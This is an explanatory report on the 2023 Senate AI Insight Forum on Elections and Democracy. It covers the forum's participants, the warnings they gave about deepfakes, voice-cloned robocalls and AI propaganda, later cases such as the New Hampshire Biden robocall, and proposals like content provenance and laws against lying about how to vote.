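# The Senate AI Insight Forum on Elections and Democracy, November 8, 2023

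## What was the forum, and who took part?

The AI Insight Forum on Elections and Democracy was a closed meeting at the United States Senate on November 8, 2023, a year before the 2024 presidential election. Eighteen invited experts discussed how artificial intelligence could affect American elections. Chuck Schumer of New York, then the Democratic majority leader, hosted it with Republicans Mike Rounds of South Dakota and Todd Young of Indiana, and Democrat Martin Heinrich of New Mexico. It was the fifth of nine AI Insight Forums that the four senators held that autumn.

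The forum was held when it was because of generative AI, software that produces new text, images, audio or video from patterns learned in existing material. ChatGPT, the chatbot that made such software famous, was not yet a year old. Generative AI also made it much easier to produce deepfakes, which are realistic synthetic or altered audio, images or video showing a person saying or doing something they did not say or do in that form.

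### Why the senators met behind closed doors

A Senate committee usually learns about a subject by holding a public hearing, where witnesses read opening statements and each senator then questions them for about five minutes. In *Majority Leader Schumer Delivers Remarks To Launch SAFE Innovation Framework*, a June 2023 speech at a Washington think tank, Schumer argued that hearings alone would not be enough for AI. He said the technology was changing too fast, Congress had little legislative history to work from, and five-minute rounds on scattered issues would not produce good policy. Even the experts, he said, were unsure which questions lawmakers should ask. He wanted developers, executives, scientists, advocates and workers to sit around one table and disagree with each other while senators listened. In their May 2024 policy roadmap, the four hosts, who called themselves the Bipartisan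 Senate AI Working Group, gave the further reason that AI does not fall neatly under any single committee.

The hosts held and moderated nine sessions. The first was a general meeting, and the other eight covered innovation, the workforce, high-impact uses such as lending and health care, elections, privacy and liability, transparency and copyright, the most serious risks from AI, and national security. Other senators and their staff could listen but not ask questions, according to MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology. The sessions were closed to the press and the public.

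The forums had no power to write or amend a bill. Axios' *Tech CEOs descend on Washington for AI forum* (2023) noted before the first one that the substantive work would happen in the committees. Elections fell to the Rules Committee, chaired by Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, which had held an ordinary public hearing on AI and elections six weeks before the elections forum. The hearing's official record, the Senate Committee on Rules and Administration's *AI and the Future of Our Elections* (2023), names the eleven senators present, including Schumer. Ari Cohn, a free-speech lawyer who testified at the hearing, also took part in the November forum.

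### The two hours

Axios reported that the forum would run from 10:30 a.m. to 12:30 p.m., with the forum on privacy and liability to follow at 2:30. According to Schumer's prepared text, *Senator Schumer Opening Statement Fifth AI Insight Forum* (2023), Schumer and Rounds would lead an hour on the risks to elections and to democracy more broadly, and Schumer and Young would lead another on how AI might improve democratic institutions. Heinrich could not join that morning. He seems to have missed only that session, since Schumer's text for the afternoon, *Senator Schumer Opening Statement Sixth AI Insight Forum* (2023), lists him as leading part of it.

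Schumer began by citing a new poll that, he said, had found that a majority of Americans, across party lines, were worried that AI would increase the spread of false and misleading information in the 2024 elections. The poll, by the Associated Press and the research institute NORC at the University of Chicago (AP-NORC, 2023), asked people what they expected, not whether they were worried. AP-NORC interviewed 1,017 adults between October 19 and 23 and asked whether AI would increase or decrease the spread of false or misleading information in the presidential election, or not make much difference. Fifty-eight percent expected an increase, 34 percent expected not much difference and 6 percent expected a decrease, with a margin of error of 4.1 percentage points. Of those who expected an increase, slightly more than half thought it would be large.

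AP-NORC's own summary of the poll, *There Is Bipartisan Concern About the Use of AI* (2023), used the same gloss as Schumer, describing the 58 percent as people who "are concerned". Other answers in the survey supported his point better. Eighty-three percent thought it would be bad for candidates to use AI to create false or misleading images or videos for their ads, and 66 percent favored a federal ban on AI content with false or misleading images in political ads. Many of these opinions were first impressions, though, since 54 percent of respondents had heard little or nothing about AI chatbots or tools and only 26 percent had ever used a chatbot.

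Next Schumer told the room that the danger was no longer theoretical, and offered three kinds of evidence. He said that deepfakes and misinformation were already reaching voters, and pointed to Slovakia, which had voted a few weeks earlier. He said that American political ads released that year had used AI-generated images and synthetic speech to show candidates in a bad light. Finally, he said that chatbots without safety filters "have already been deployed" to sway millions of individual voters. This last claim is the weakest, because he named no campaign, company or country that had used chatbots this way. In his June speech he had said only that they *can* now be deployed for this purpose.

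He also praised two bills on AI-made political ads that Klobuchar was leading, and added that more would have to be done.

In his closing text, *Senator Schumer Closing Statement Fifth AI Insight Forum* (2023), Schumer said the aim had been a better understanding of the problem rather than a single solution. He listed four takeaways:

1. AI, if left unchecked, poses serious risks to democracy and to the integrity of elections.
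2. If guardrails come quickly, AI could strengthen democratic institutions, voter education and civic engagement.
3. Both parties, Congress, the administration, companies and civil society would all have to help create and enforce those guardrails.
4. Time was short, because 2024 would bring the first national elections with widely available AI tools that could speed up the spread of false information.

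Nearly all of this was already in his opening remarks two hours before.

### The eighteen participants

*US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker* (Miller, 2023), a running account for the news site Tech Policy Press, lists the positions participants held at the time. The hosts' official roster has the same eighteen names but dates from May 2024, by which time Alex Stamos, Jessica Brandt and Yael Eisenstat had left the jobs shown here.

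| Group | Participant | Position in November 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| State officials and their association | Jocelyn Benson | Secretary of State of Michigan |
| | Deidre Henderson | Lieutenant Governor of Utah |
| | Amy Cohen | Executive director, National Association of State Election Directors |
| Companies | Matt Masterson | Director of information integrity, Microsoft |
| | Neil Potts | Vice president of public policy for trust and safety, Facebook (Meta) |
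| | Dave Vorhaus | Director of global elections integrity, Google |
| | Andy Parsons | Senior director, Content Authenticity Initiative, Adobe |
| Civil rights and democracy groups | Damon Hewitt | President, Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law |
| | Melanie Campbell | President, National Coalition on Black Civic Participation |
| | Yael Eisenstat | Vice president, Anti-Defamation League, which campaigns against antisemitism and hate |
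| | Lawrence Norden | Senior director for elections and government, Brennan Center for Justice, a liberal law and policy institute |
| Think tanks | Jessica Brandt | Policy director for AI and emerging technology, Brookings Institution (center-left) |
| | Jennifer Huddleston | Technology policy research fellow, Cato Institute (libertarian) |
| | Kara Frederick | Director of the Tech Policy Center, Heritage Foundation (conservative) |
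| | Ari Cohn | Free speech counsel, TechFreedom (a technology policy group wary of regulation) |
| Security and election-law experts | Alex Stamos | Director, Stanford Internet Observatory, which studied abuse of online platforms |
| | Michael Chertoff | Co-founder of the Chertoff Group, a security consultancy, and former Secretary of Homeland Security |
| | Ben Ginsberg | Visiting fellow, Hoover Institution, and a longtime Republican election lawyer |

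Benson, a Democrat, and Henderson, a Republican, were their states' chief election officers, in charge of election administration, which means registering voters, running polling places and counting votes. According to the Michigan Secretary of State's press release, *Secretary Benson calls for federal, state laws to protect elections* (2023), Benson also represented the nation's secretaries of state. In her written statement, *AI Insight Forum* (2023), she said more loosely that she represented "the larger community of state election officials".

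Schumer called the group balanced and bipartisan. Judging by the participants listed in the table, that is mostly fair. They included people who wanted new federal rules and people who doubted the need for them. Huddleston, for example, told Axios before the meeting that she would argue for light-touch regulation. Four of the eighteen participants, or 22 percent, came from companies. Miller counted 44 industry participants out of 108 across the first six forums, about 41 percent.

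Nobody at the forum came from a campaign, a party committee or a television broadcaster, the groups that make, pay for and air most political ads. Nobody came from the Federal Election Commission, which enforces federal campaign finance law, or from a county or city election office, although local offices do most of the work of running American elections.

### Criticism of the format

The loudest complaints about the series date from its first session, on September 13, when Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and other technology executives met more than sixty-five senators. Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Zuckerberg Lead Parade of Tech Titans to Senate AI Event* reported that some senators, attendees and policy experts had reservations about the heavy industry presence and the private setting. Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat who attended, called closed sessions for tech giants a "terrible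 precedent" for making law and asked why even the press had to stay out. According to Miller, some journalists saw scripted political theater.

The complaint about industry applies much less to the elections forum. Julia Stoyanovich, a New York University professor who took part in the fourth forum, told Miller that the first had been unbalanced and that she was glad the later ones included more diverse voices. The German Marshall Fund's *Taking Stock of the First AI Insight Forum* proposes a short-term test of whether lawmakers heard from a diverse range of experts. The November meeting does reasonably well on that test.

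Even with a better guest list, the forum was held in private. Its hosts, the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group, defended this in their roadmap by saying they wanted an "unvarnished discussion" in which experts could challenge each other. Some of that probably happened. Eisenstat told Miller that, with Adobe's representative in the room, she had raised press reports that Adobe was selling AI-made images of the Israel-Gaza conflict. But two hours divided among eighteen people is under seven minutes each, even if the senators said nothing. That is little more than the five-minute questioning the format was meant to improve on. Participants in the fourth forum, which had sixteen people and the same two hours, complained of being rushed.

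It is also unclear how many senators heard the discussion. Miller published a list of eleven, besides the hosts, who attended at least part of the morning or afternoon forum on November 8: Booker, Cantwell, Durbin, Hickenlooper, King, Klobuchar, Merkley, Padilla, Shaheen, Warner and Warnock. The list does not specify which forum each senator attended. Klobuchar is the only one separately reported, also by Miller, to have been at the elections forum. Ten of the eleven were Democrats, and the other, Angus King of Maine, is an independent who sits with them. If the list is complete, the two Republican hosts were the only Republican senators at either forum.

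### What is on the record

Schumer's office does not appear to have published a transcript. After the second forum it posted the U.S. Senate's *Statements From The Second Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence*, a page of participants' individual statements. The record of the fifth forum likewise consists of written statements, one submitted by each of the eighteen participants. These are the best evidence of what the participants believed and wanted, but they don't reliably show what anyone said aloud or how others replied. Henderson's, for example, is written as a letter.

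Schumer's remarks also survive as prepared texts. If his staff drafted the closing before the meeting began, which would be normal practice, his four takeaways reveal little about the two hours of discussion before it. The Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group later published a one-paragraph summary of the discussion, but it attributes views only to "participants" or "some participants", so it doesn't show how many people held each view.

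The remaining evidence is what people told reporters afterwards, which is partial and sometimes garbled. The Washington Examiner's *Schumer artificial intelligence forums address elections and privacy* reported Klobuchar's statement that Microsoft, Meta and Google had endorsed her legislation during the forum. The newspaper identified the legislation as the Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act and said it would require disclaimers on AI-generated ads. That act would actually ban certain deceptive content, and a different Klobuchar bill would require the disclaimers. Miller confirms that Microsoft endorsed the ban but doesn't mention an endorsement from Meta or Google, so it is uncertain what, if anything, those two companies agreed to at the forum.

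## What dangers did participants describe, and how have the warnings held up?

Most of the dangers described in the written statements predate generative AI. People were already lying to voters about how to vote, breaking into campaign email and trying to get eligible voters struck from the rolls. Participants mainly argued that AI would make these tactics cheaper, faster and more convincing. Cohen, who represented state election directors, wrote that officials had dealt with messages such as "Democrats vote on Tuesday, Republicans vote on Wednesday" for as long as their profession had existed. Assessing each warning therefore means asking how much AI adds to an existing method.

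### Lies about how and where to vote

Benson began with what she called hyperlocal disinformation. Polling place locations are public, so anyone could write false messages about particular sites. One voter might get a text warning of long lines at his precinct, while another might see a post claiming that flooding had moved her polling place. Voters are more likely to believe a message that names their own site. Michigan has 1,520 local jurisdictions, so inventing a plausible story for each by hand would take time. An ordinary mail-merge program could insert the place names, but generative AI can also write a different story for each place.

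Benson wrote that foreign influence operations once needed considerable resources to sound credible in several languages, but AI models make translation easy. Fact-checkers may never see the translated messages, especially on closed messaging services such as WhatsApp, which are popular in many language-minority communities and let a user message hundreds of people at once.

Besides fake text, Norden expected fake pictures, such as images of a disaster at a polling place or of election workers turning voters away. He thought people trying to suppress votes might eventually use systems that talk with a voter, judge the voter's emotional state from tone and mannerisms, and adjust their arguments accordingly.

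Cohen worried most about AI-generated audio. In 2023 most AI-generated pictures and videos still had what she called a tell, which a careful viewer could find by counting fingers or studying the background, but a cloned voice on the phone has no such clue. Voters who recognize a robocall as fake can rarely record it, so officials must spend time and labor tracking down secondhand reports. She added that few people know the name of their state's chief election official, let alone the official's voice, and even fewer know their local official.

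These two points are in some tension. If voters have never heard their election official, an impostor hardly needs a voice clone, because any confident stranger could claim the title. Cloning is most useful when the audience already knows the voice. Cohen's concern about impersonation is still fair, because the more voters trust election officials, the more an impostor can gain by posing as one. The nation's secretaries of state had been running a campaign since January 2020 to teach voters that election officials are the people to trust.

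### The Wohl and Burkman robocalls

*Written Statement of Damon T. Hewitt* (Hewitt, 2023) gave the most detailed example at the forum, a lawsuit that Hewitt's organization had brought over robocalls made to Black voters in the summer of 2020. The example did not involve AI. The lead plaintiff was the National Coalition on Black Civic Participation, whose president, Melanie Campbell, also took part in the forum.

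The court's decision in *National Coalition on Black Civic Participation v. Wohl*, reproduced by FindLaw, describes the scheme. In 2019 Jacob Wohl, a political operative, drafted a plan to raise money to suppress turnout among groups that tend to vote Democratic, including Black voters. On August 24, 2020, he recruited a Black voice actress through a Craigslist ad. She received $250 for reading his script. Wohl emailed the recording to his partner, the lobbyist Jack Burkman, and suggested sending it to "black neighborhoods" in seven cities. Burkman had already paid a robocall company $1,000. On August 26 the company sent the recording to 85,307 phone numbers in zip codes from New York to Minneapolis.

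On the recording, a woman calling herself Tamika Taylor said she was from a civil rights organization, Project 1599. She told listeners that if they voted by mail, their details would go into a public database that police would use to track down people with old warrants and credit card companies would use to collect debts. She added that the Centers for Disease Control wanted mail-voting records to track people for mandatory vaccines. All of this was false. Project 1599 was really a political group that Wohl and Burkman had founded, mostly to target Democratic candidates.

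The calls cost a little over one cent per number. The coalition spent $10,000 to $20,000 in staff time and other resources to counter them, roughly eight to sixteen times what the two men had paid for the voice and the calls combined. Most of the eight individual plaintiffs described anger or fear. One, a man with an old nonviolent conviction, voted in person that November but later had his name removed from the voter rolls so that nobody could use his information to intimidate him. The accounts of eight plaintiffs can't establish how many other recipients gave up on voting by mail or on voting at all.

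In October 2020 Judge Victor Marrero of the federal court in Manhattan issued a restraining order against the two men and made them send corrective robocalls, according to Reagan (2023), in *Enjoining False Robocalls About Voting by Mail*. That month they admitted in court that they had written the message and had it sent. In March 2023 Marrero ruled for the plaintiffs on every claim without a trial, finding that the men had violated the Voting Rights Act, which forbids intimidating voters, and the Ku Klux Klan Act, a Reconstruction-era law against conspiracies to deprive people of their rights.

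Reagan notes that under a consent decree of April 2024, the men agreed to pay the plaintiffs $393,000 over time. New York's attorney general, who had joined the suit, put the settlement at up to $1.25 million, including money for her own office. Her statement appears in Style Magazine's *Individuals Behind Robocalls to Intimidate Black Voters Agree to Pay*.

Both men also faced criminal charges. They pleaded guilty to telecommunications fraud in Ohio in 2022. In Michigan, where nearly 12,000 Detroit residents had received the call, they fought the charges up to the state supreme court three times. They finally pleaded no contest and got one year of probation in December 2025, more than five years after the calls, according to the Michigan Department of Attorney General's *Burkman and Wohl Sentenced for Intimidating Voters in Robocall Case* (2025).

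Hewitt argued that AI would improve on nearly every step. A caller could buy lists of Black voters for as little as eight cents a person and refine them with predictive software, instead of using zip codes as a stand-in for race. Generative AI could write and record the message in many languages almost at once, in the voice of a public figure, an election official or a relative. The caller could then target the same voters online with ads, emails and fake accounts.

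Judging by his own figures, money appears to be the smaller part of the change. At eight cents a name, a list of 85,307 people would cost more than $6,800, several times the price of the original scheme, while doing without the actress would save only $250. Wohl and Burkman could already afford their crime. In 2020, however, they couldn't sound like someone their listeners already trusted, or say something different to each of them. They were also unusually easy to catch, because the caller ID showed Burkman's name and personal phone number, and the recording named both men. A more careful operator with the same $1,250 would have been much harder to catch, with or without AI.

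### Propaganda and floods of messages

In the forum's best-known estimate, Stamos (2023) wrote in *U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum* that one person with free tools could now produce 100,000 pieces of English-language propaganda, work that had once taken a team of 20 to 40 people in Russia or China. Stamos was Facebook's chief security officer during the 2016 election, when Russian operatives used the platform to influence American voters, so he had some basis for the comparison.

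In the research he cited, he and his colleagues found that a language model could write propaganda as persuasive as text from real covert campaigns, with less human work and at lower cost. That supports the direction of his claim, but the headcount is his own extrapolation. Besides text, a propagandist still needs accounts that platforms don't remove and readers who pay attention.

Stamos had a stronger case about detection. Investigators had been finding coordinated accounts partly by searching for repeated text, which a language model can avoid by phrasing one message thousands of ways. Brandt (2023) made the same point in *Statement of Jessica Brandt* and added that generative AI would let propagandists test many versions of a message before spreading the ones that worked. She thought this would help China in particular, because its operations had at times misread the societies they targeted.

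Brandt also described floods of messages aimed at officials rather than voters. Someone could send members of Congress large numbers of letters, each worded differently, and give them a false picture of what their constituents want. Norden cited a precedent from 2017, when bots sent the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone and broadcast networks, millions of comments from fake constituents asking it to repeal its net neutrality rules. Hundreds of thousands of those comments were technically unique but shared the same sentence and paragraph structure, a clue that would disappear with newer models. Norden feared that election offices could face similar floods of phone calls and public records requests, each seemingly from a different person, meant to keep staff from their work.

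Benson warned that AI could help people flood local officials and poll workers with threats. She wrote that intimidation was already driving good people out of these jobs.

### Break-ins and voter rolls

In phishing, an attacker sends a message that tricks someone into giving up a password or opening a harmful file. Cohen explained that election offices are exposed because voters and others email them important documents as attachments, so staff have to open mail from strangers. Many phishing emails used to be recognizable by their clumsy English, but attackers can now fix it with AI at almost no cost. Brandt recalled that phishing had been essential to Russia's theft and leaking of emails in 2016, and noted that congressional campaigns are often small, new organizations with little to spend on security.

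Participants could point to real cases here, though not from elections. Chertoff (2023), in *AI Forum statement by Michael Chertoff*, described a break-in that the technology company Retool had reported in August 2023. It involved a caller who cloned an employee's voice, claimed to be from the IT team, and knew the office floor plan and coworkers' names. Chertoff worried most about combined attacks, such as breaking into a trusted system and then using it to spread false information to selected people.

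The threat to voter rolls is different because the people using AI might be officials, or citizens acting within the law. States must update their rolls by removing people who have died or moved. Benson warned that a model trained on past removals could repeat their biases, harming communities of color, students and people without stable housing. In some states, private citizens can also challenge another person's registration. Norden wrote that activists had filed tens of thousands of these challenges in the 2022 midterms after searching public records. AI could collect such records from across the web, match them against the rolls and fill in the challenge forms. This matching is unreliable because databases contain typing errors and old addresses, and people's living arrangements vary.

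The activists of 2022 made their challenges without generative AI, which makes this warning plausible but also hard to check. If challenges rose later, someone would have to find out what software the challengers had used before attributing the rise to AI.

### The liar's dividend

Several participants worried more that people would stop believing anything than that they would believe fakes. Because people know that convincing fakes exist, a person can gain an advantage by dismissing genuine evidence as fake, which is called the liar's dividend. Stamos described politicians using it to discredit real recordings or have them removed. Brandt and Norden both pointed to the war between Israel and Hamas, then a month old, in which people were already disregarding real images because they might be AI-generated.

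*Statement of Melanie L. Campbell* notes that even the specter of AI could lower voters' confidence in results and their willingness to vote. If so, public warnings about deepfakes can also do harm, and the forum contributed to the problem in a small way, since it was led by the Senate majority leader and its warnings were prominent.

*Statement of Jennifer Huddleston* (2023) describes the same skepticism as potentially healthy. It argues that people learned that cameras could deceive, and that they would also learn to look at a video's context as well as the video. Both effects could well happen together, since a voter who doubts everything is harder to fool with a fake but also harder to convince with a genuine recording. It is difficult to measure which effect is larger, because even a well-documented false denial doesn't show how many people would have believed the evidence without the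 denial.

Henderson put most of the blame on people. She wrote that public trust was the one critical element in short supply, and that nothing frustrated her more than elected officials who cast doubt on elections without evidence. Her example of AI going wrong was an accidental error. Utah's chief technology officer had asked a popular chatbot to name leaders of the state legislature, and its answer included someone who did not exist.

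### Campaigns that can't keep up

Ginsberg (2023), a lawyer who had represented candidates and parties for four decades, warned in *Statement to the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum* that AI would help outside groups drown them out. These groups can take money from sources that the law closes to candidates. In 2022 they outspent all the candidates combined in 55 of the most competitive federal races, including Pennsylvania's Senate race, where they spent $249 million against the candidates' $167 million. Ginsberg wrote that campaigns would now need more money for bigger teams to spot and answer fakes, better tools for finding voters, and more advertising.

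Huddleston expected AI to lower the cost of making ads, which should help a poor campaign more than a wealthy one, so it isn't obvious that AI favors the richer side. By Ginsberg's figures, independent spending by non-party groups on congressional races had already risen from $14.7 million in 2004 to $1.678 billion in 2020, before any of the tools the forum discussed were in wide use. Further growth after 2023 would therefore be weak evidence of AI's effect.

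### Doubts at the forum

Some of the strongest doubts came from participants who also gave warnings. Cohen wrote that election officials were unsure whether AI created any new risks to elections, although all of those she had spoken to expected it to worsen existing ones. Brandt said it was "not clear why an actor would choose to use AI-generated content" for robocalls giving false polling instructions, since a simpler recording, or a real one taken out of context, would probably work just as well. She thought robocalls that could hold a conversation were a more novel possibility.

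Ari Cohn, a free-speech lawyer, cited studies finding deepfakes no more persuasive than other deceptive media. This conflicts less with Stamos's argument than it may seem to, because Stamos was talking about how much propaganda one person could now produce with AI. The research he relied on found AI-written propaganda as persuasive as human-written propaganda, not more so. If both men were right, the quantity of deceptive material is a greater worry than a single brilliant fake on the eve of an election.

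### The New Hampshire robocall

A test of the warnings came less than eleven weeks after the forum. On January 21, 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters got a call in what sounded like President Biden's voice. It told them to "save your vote for the November election," implying that they couldn't vote in both. The caller ID falsely showed the number of a prominent local Democrat.

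Steve Kramer, a political consultant, was behind the call. He had worked for Dean Phillips, one of Biden's challengers, whose campaign denied any involvement. Kramer had paid a New Orleans magician $150 to make the recording, according to AP's *Political consultant defies court order in lawsuit over AI robocalls*. He later testified that he had meant the call as a warning about AI, and described it as "my one good deed this year".

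This was very close to what Hewitt and Cohen had described, with a president in place of an election official. It also partly answers Brandt's question. The clone cost only $100 less than Wohl and Burkman's actress, so the saving was a weak reason to use AI. But the clone let Kramer borrow the president's authority when addressing the president's own supporters. A good human impressionist might have done the same, but with AI Kramer didn't have to find one.

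Biden won the primary as a write-in candidate, but his win does not show whether the call kept any of his supporters at home.

The FCC responded quickly, ruling in February 2024 in *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers from Unwanted Robocalls* that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act, the main federal law on robocalls. The ruling applied the law's existing restrictions to AI voices and did not ban all of them. As a legal analysis on JD Supra pointed out, the FCC overstated this when it announced in a headline that it had made AI-generated voices in robocalls illegal. The ruling was not purely a reaction to New Hampshire, since the FCC had already suggested this reading in an inquiry it opened on November 16, 2023, eight days after the forum.

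Punishing Kramer proved harder. The FCC fined him $6 million in September 2024. An FCC lawyer told CyberScoop that the agency counted $1,000 for each of 3,000 calls with a false caller ID, then doubled the total because the conduct was egregious. The base amount was therefore for caller ID spoofing, which doesn't require AI. Lingo Telecom, which transmitted the calls, agreed to pay $1 million.

In June 2025 a New Hampshire jury acquitted Kramer of all 22 charges, 11 felony counts of voter suppression and 11 counts of impersonating a candidate, according to New Hampshire Public Radio's *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty* (2025). He had argued that the state's voter suppression law did not apply because the primary, held in defiance of the national party, was only a straw poll. That November a federal judge ordered him to pay $7,500 to each of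 three voters who had sued him, and barred him from doing the same thing anywhere in the country. Kramer had not appeared in court to defend himself against the lawsuit. He told AP that he wouldn't pay the voters, and he has also refused to pay the FCC.

### What the record can and cannot settle

The warning about cloned voices quickly came true. The Cato Institute, Huddleston's employer, thinks the broader fear that deepfakes would overwhelm voters has not been borne out. In a later comment on AI and democracy, it called the New Hampshire call perhaps the closest anyone had come. Cato was skeptical from the start, and it offered a judgment rather than a count of cases. Still, a fake that plainly swung a national election would be hard to miss, so Cato's choice of a primary robocall as the nearest example counts against the most dramatic predictions.

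The scarcity of known cases is much weaker evidence against the warnings about less visible threats. People noticed Kramer's call because it reached thousands of homes in an imitation of President Biden's voice, and Kramer then admitted to it. A false message about one precinct, shared in a closed WhatsApp group in a language few fact-checkers read, might never be discovered. The same is true of the propaganda Stamos and Brandt described, because varied text is harder for investigators to find. Court records can establish who sent a message and what it said, but finding out whether it changed anyone's vote takes a controlled experiment.

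## What did participants propose besides rules for political ads?

Participants sent the senators dozens of recommendations. Most of those that didn't concern political ads would help people check where a picture or recording came from, punish lies about how to vote, make technology companies answerable for their products, or support election offices. But Cohen doubted that any policy could still affect the 2024 election, and Stamos thought private companies would have to take many of the necessary steps.

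### Provenance and watermarking

Provenance is a record attached to a file that shows where it came from and how it was changed. Watermarking puts a visible or machine-readable mark in AI-made content so that people or software can recognize it.

Parsons (2023), Adobe's representative, explained in his written statement how a provenance system called Content Credentials works. A photographer can have her editing software attach her name, the date, the tools she used and the changes she made. The software signs this record digitally, so later tampering shows. On a site that supports the system, a viewer clicks an icon to read the record. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which Adobe helped found, publishes the underlying standard, which anyone may use for free.

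A screenshot of a signed picture is a new file with no record attached, so the standard also supports an invisible watermark in the picture that links back to the record. Adobe's Verify website can also match a picture to credentials stored online.

Google was testing SynthID, a watermark that works without such a record. Vorhaus (2023), in *United States Senate AI Insight Forum*, said that it hides an invisible signal in the pixels of an AI-generated image and that Google's software can detect the signal even after common edits. Vorhaus acknowledged that SynthID was not infallible, and only a limited number of Google's cloud customers had it at the time.

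Support for these techniques was broad. Norden asked Congress to explore requiring AI developers to watermark their output and to fund provenance research. Chertoff thought both techniques could play a significant role, and Brandt wanted engineers to continue their work on provenance. Parsons went furthest, wanting Congress to require campaigns to attach credentials to everything they put online and to stop platforms from removing them. Some of this support came from interested parties. Adobe makes software that attaches the credentials, and Chertoff disclosed that he advised Truepic, another company behind the standard.

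The main difficulty is what viewers should conclude from an unmarked file. Parsons hoped people would learn to distrust such files. Stamos feared that viewers who expect fakes to be labeled might trust an unmarked fake, which anyone can make with open-source tools. Parsons's solution also has a drawback, at least until most phones and cameras attach credentials. If voters distrust every unmarked file, they will also distrust a genuine phone video of a politician misbehaving, making it easier for the politician to dismiss the video as fake, an advantage known as the liar's dividend.

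Provenance works better for people who want to prove their own material is real. In *Protecting Elections and Safeguarding Democracy in the Age of AI*, Masterson (2023) recommended it mainly for this purpose, so that campaigns could claim their authentic videos and voters could reject the rest. An election office could do the same with its announcements.

Cohen objected that a mark only software can read would do little to stop false information from spreading. She wrote that most people won't run a technical check, especially on a subject as emotional as elections, and that misinformed people were still sharing widely debunked images from past elections. She wanted marks that people could read and that worked the same way across the internet.

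Even a readable label can get lost, as happened with the AI-made war images that Eisenstat raised at the forum. Users had uploaded them to Adobe's picture marketplace, which required sellers to disclose the use of AI and labeled the images. The Decoder reported that the pictures then appeared around the internet with no sign that they were fake. Some had carried the warning only in the fine print of the sales page, according to a news summary in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Generative AI Adobe stock images depicting the Israel and Palestine conflict*. In her written statement, Eisenstat (2023) called authentication crucial but insufficient, because platforms' recommendation systems would still spread falsehoods.

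Visible labels can also be accurate but useless. Parsons imagined a candidate who uses AI to remove a distracting background from a photo of herself shaking hands with voters. An "AI" label would be correct even though the handshake was real. Huddleston expected people to tire of labels on such harmless edits and start ignoring all labels. In July 2024, Meta changed its "Made with AI" label to "AI info" after photographers complained that it was appearing on pictures they had only retouched, according to Axios' *AI's detection gap opens new vulnerabilities* (2024). That December, Lisinska and Castro (2024) argued in *Why AI-Generated Content Labeling Mandates Fall Short* that mandatory labeling was neither reasonable nor effective, particularly if it relied on watermarks.

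Companies have adopted the technology anyway. Fortune reported in January 2024 that OpenAI had agreed to add Content Credentials to images from DALL·E 3. Adobe itself attached them automatically in Firefly, its image generator, but left them optional in Photoshop. TikTok began using them to label AI-generated content in May 2024, according to Shibu in Entrepreneur.

Platforms still lose provenance records. Particle News' *DHS Confirms AI Video Use as White House Post Highlights Gaps* reports that labels had gone missing on X and the Pentagon's public media site. It adds that Adobe's initiative mainly labels content made entirely by AI, which leaves a gap for altered photographs, such as the doctored picture the White House posted of a woman arrested at an immigration protest. Parsons had asked the federal government to set an example by attaching provenance data to its own content. California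 has since taken up his demand about platforms. A state law signed in October 2025 prohibits large platforms, starting in January 2027, from knowingly stripping provenance data.

### A law against lying about how to vote

Norden asked Congress to restrict knowingly false information about how, when and where to vote or register, if it is spread to keep people from voting. Ari Cohn, the free-speech lawyer, also backed a law against knowingly false statements of this kind.

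Their agreement is understandable because such a law would not require anyone to judge whether a political argument is fair. A court can check the date of an election or the address of a polling place. The law would also apply equally to a deepfake, a flyer and a text message. The Supreme Court had already indicated in *Minnesota Voters Alliance v. Mansky* (2018) that states may prohibit messages intended to mislead voters about voting procedures.

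A recent federal case had shown how awkward it was to punish such lies without a specific law. In November 2016 Douglass Mackey, who ran a popular far-right Twitter account under the name Ricky Vaughn, posted fake Hillary Clinton campaign ads saying that her supporters could vote by texting her name to a number. Texts came from at least 4,900 phone numbers, though this does not show how many of the senders believed they had voted. Prosecutors charged Mackey under a Reconstruction-era law against conspiring to deprive people of their rights, and a jury in Brooklyn convicted him in March 2023. Three weeks before the forum, a judge sentenced him to seven months in prison.

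In July 2025 the federal appeals court in New York threw out Mackey's conviction and ordered an acquittal. Members of private online groups had discussed spreading the images, but the court found too little evidence that he had knowingly joined their plan. The law punishes conspiracies, so posting the images himself was not enough, even if he had meant to stop people from voting. The court did not need to decide whether the Constitution protected the posts.

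This leaves a gap where the forum's witnesses expected AI to matter. Stamos warned that one person could now do the work of a propaganda team, and a person acting alone is not part of a conspiracy. Benson proposed making the use of AI an aggravating factor in existing crimes against voting rights, but that would not cover acts that aren't already crimes. The law that Norden and Cohn wanted would fill the gap.

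It would still be hard to enforce. Mackey testified that his posts were jokes, and Steve Kramer, who was behind the fake Biden robocall in New Hampshire, called it a warning. If a law requires proof of intent, such defendants can dispute theirs. Dropping the requirement would be worse, since a volunteer who gave out the wrong polling place by mistake could be prosecuted. Senders in Russia or China also have little reason to fear American prosecution.

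Congress has considered bills like this since at least 2007, when then-Senator Barack Obama introduced the Deceptive Practices and Voter Intimidation Prevention Act. None had become law by the time the court ruled on Mackey.

### Legal duties for companies

Hewitt thought punishment after an election came too late. He wanted Congress to require companies that develop and deploy AI to prevent harm in advance. They would have to test their systems for discrimination before and after release. They would also owe the public a duty of care, so they would have to offer safe and effective products and could be sued if they didn't. He also wanted limits on data, so that nobody could combine voter records with private information to target people without safeguards.

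Campbell proposed requiring companies to explain how their algorithms select content and use personal data, and to let users opt out of targeting. She also wanted Congress to require strong content moderation.

Eisenstat asked for regular public reports from AI developers and suggested requiring red teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave before its public release. She had good reason to distrust voluntary action. In 2018, when she worked on political advertising at Facebook, her team drew up a plan to scan ads for false voting information ahead of the US midterms. By her account, the plan was entirely achievable, but senior managers rejected it, partly because it would not "scale globally."

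Stamos wanted Congress to pass the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, which would make large social media companies give outside researchers access to public posts and basic figures on how widely those posts spread. Twitter had recently ended its data agreements with universities. Without such access, researchers would struggle to find foreign influence campaigns, and the public would have to rely on what the companies themselves reported.

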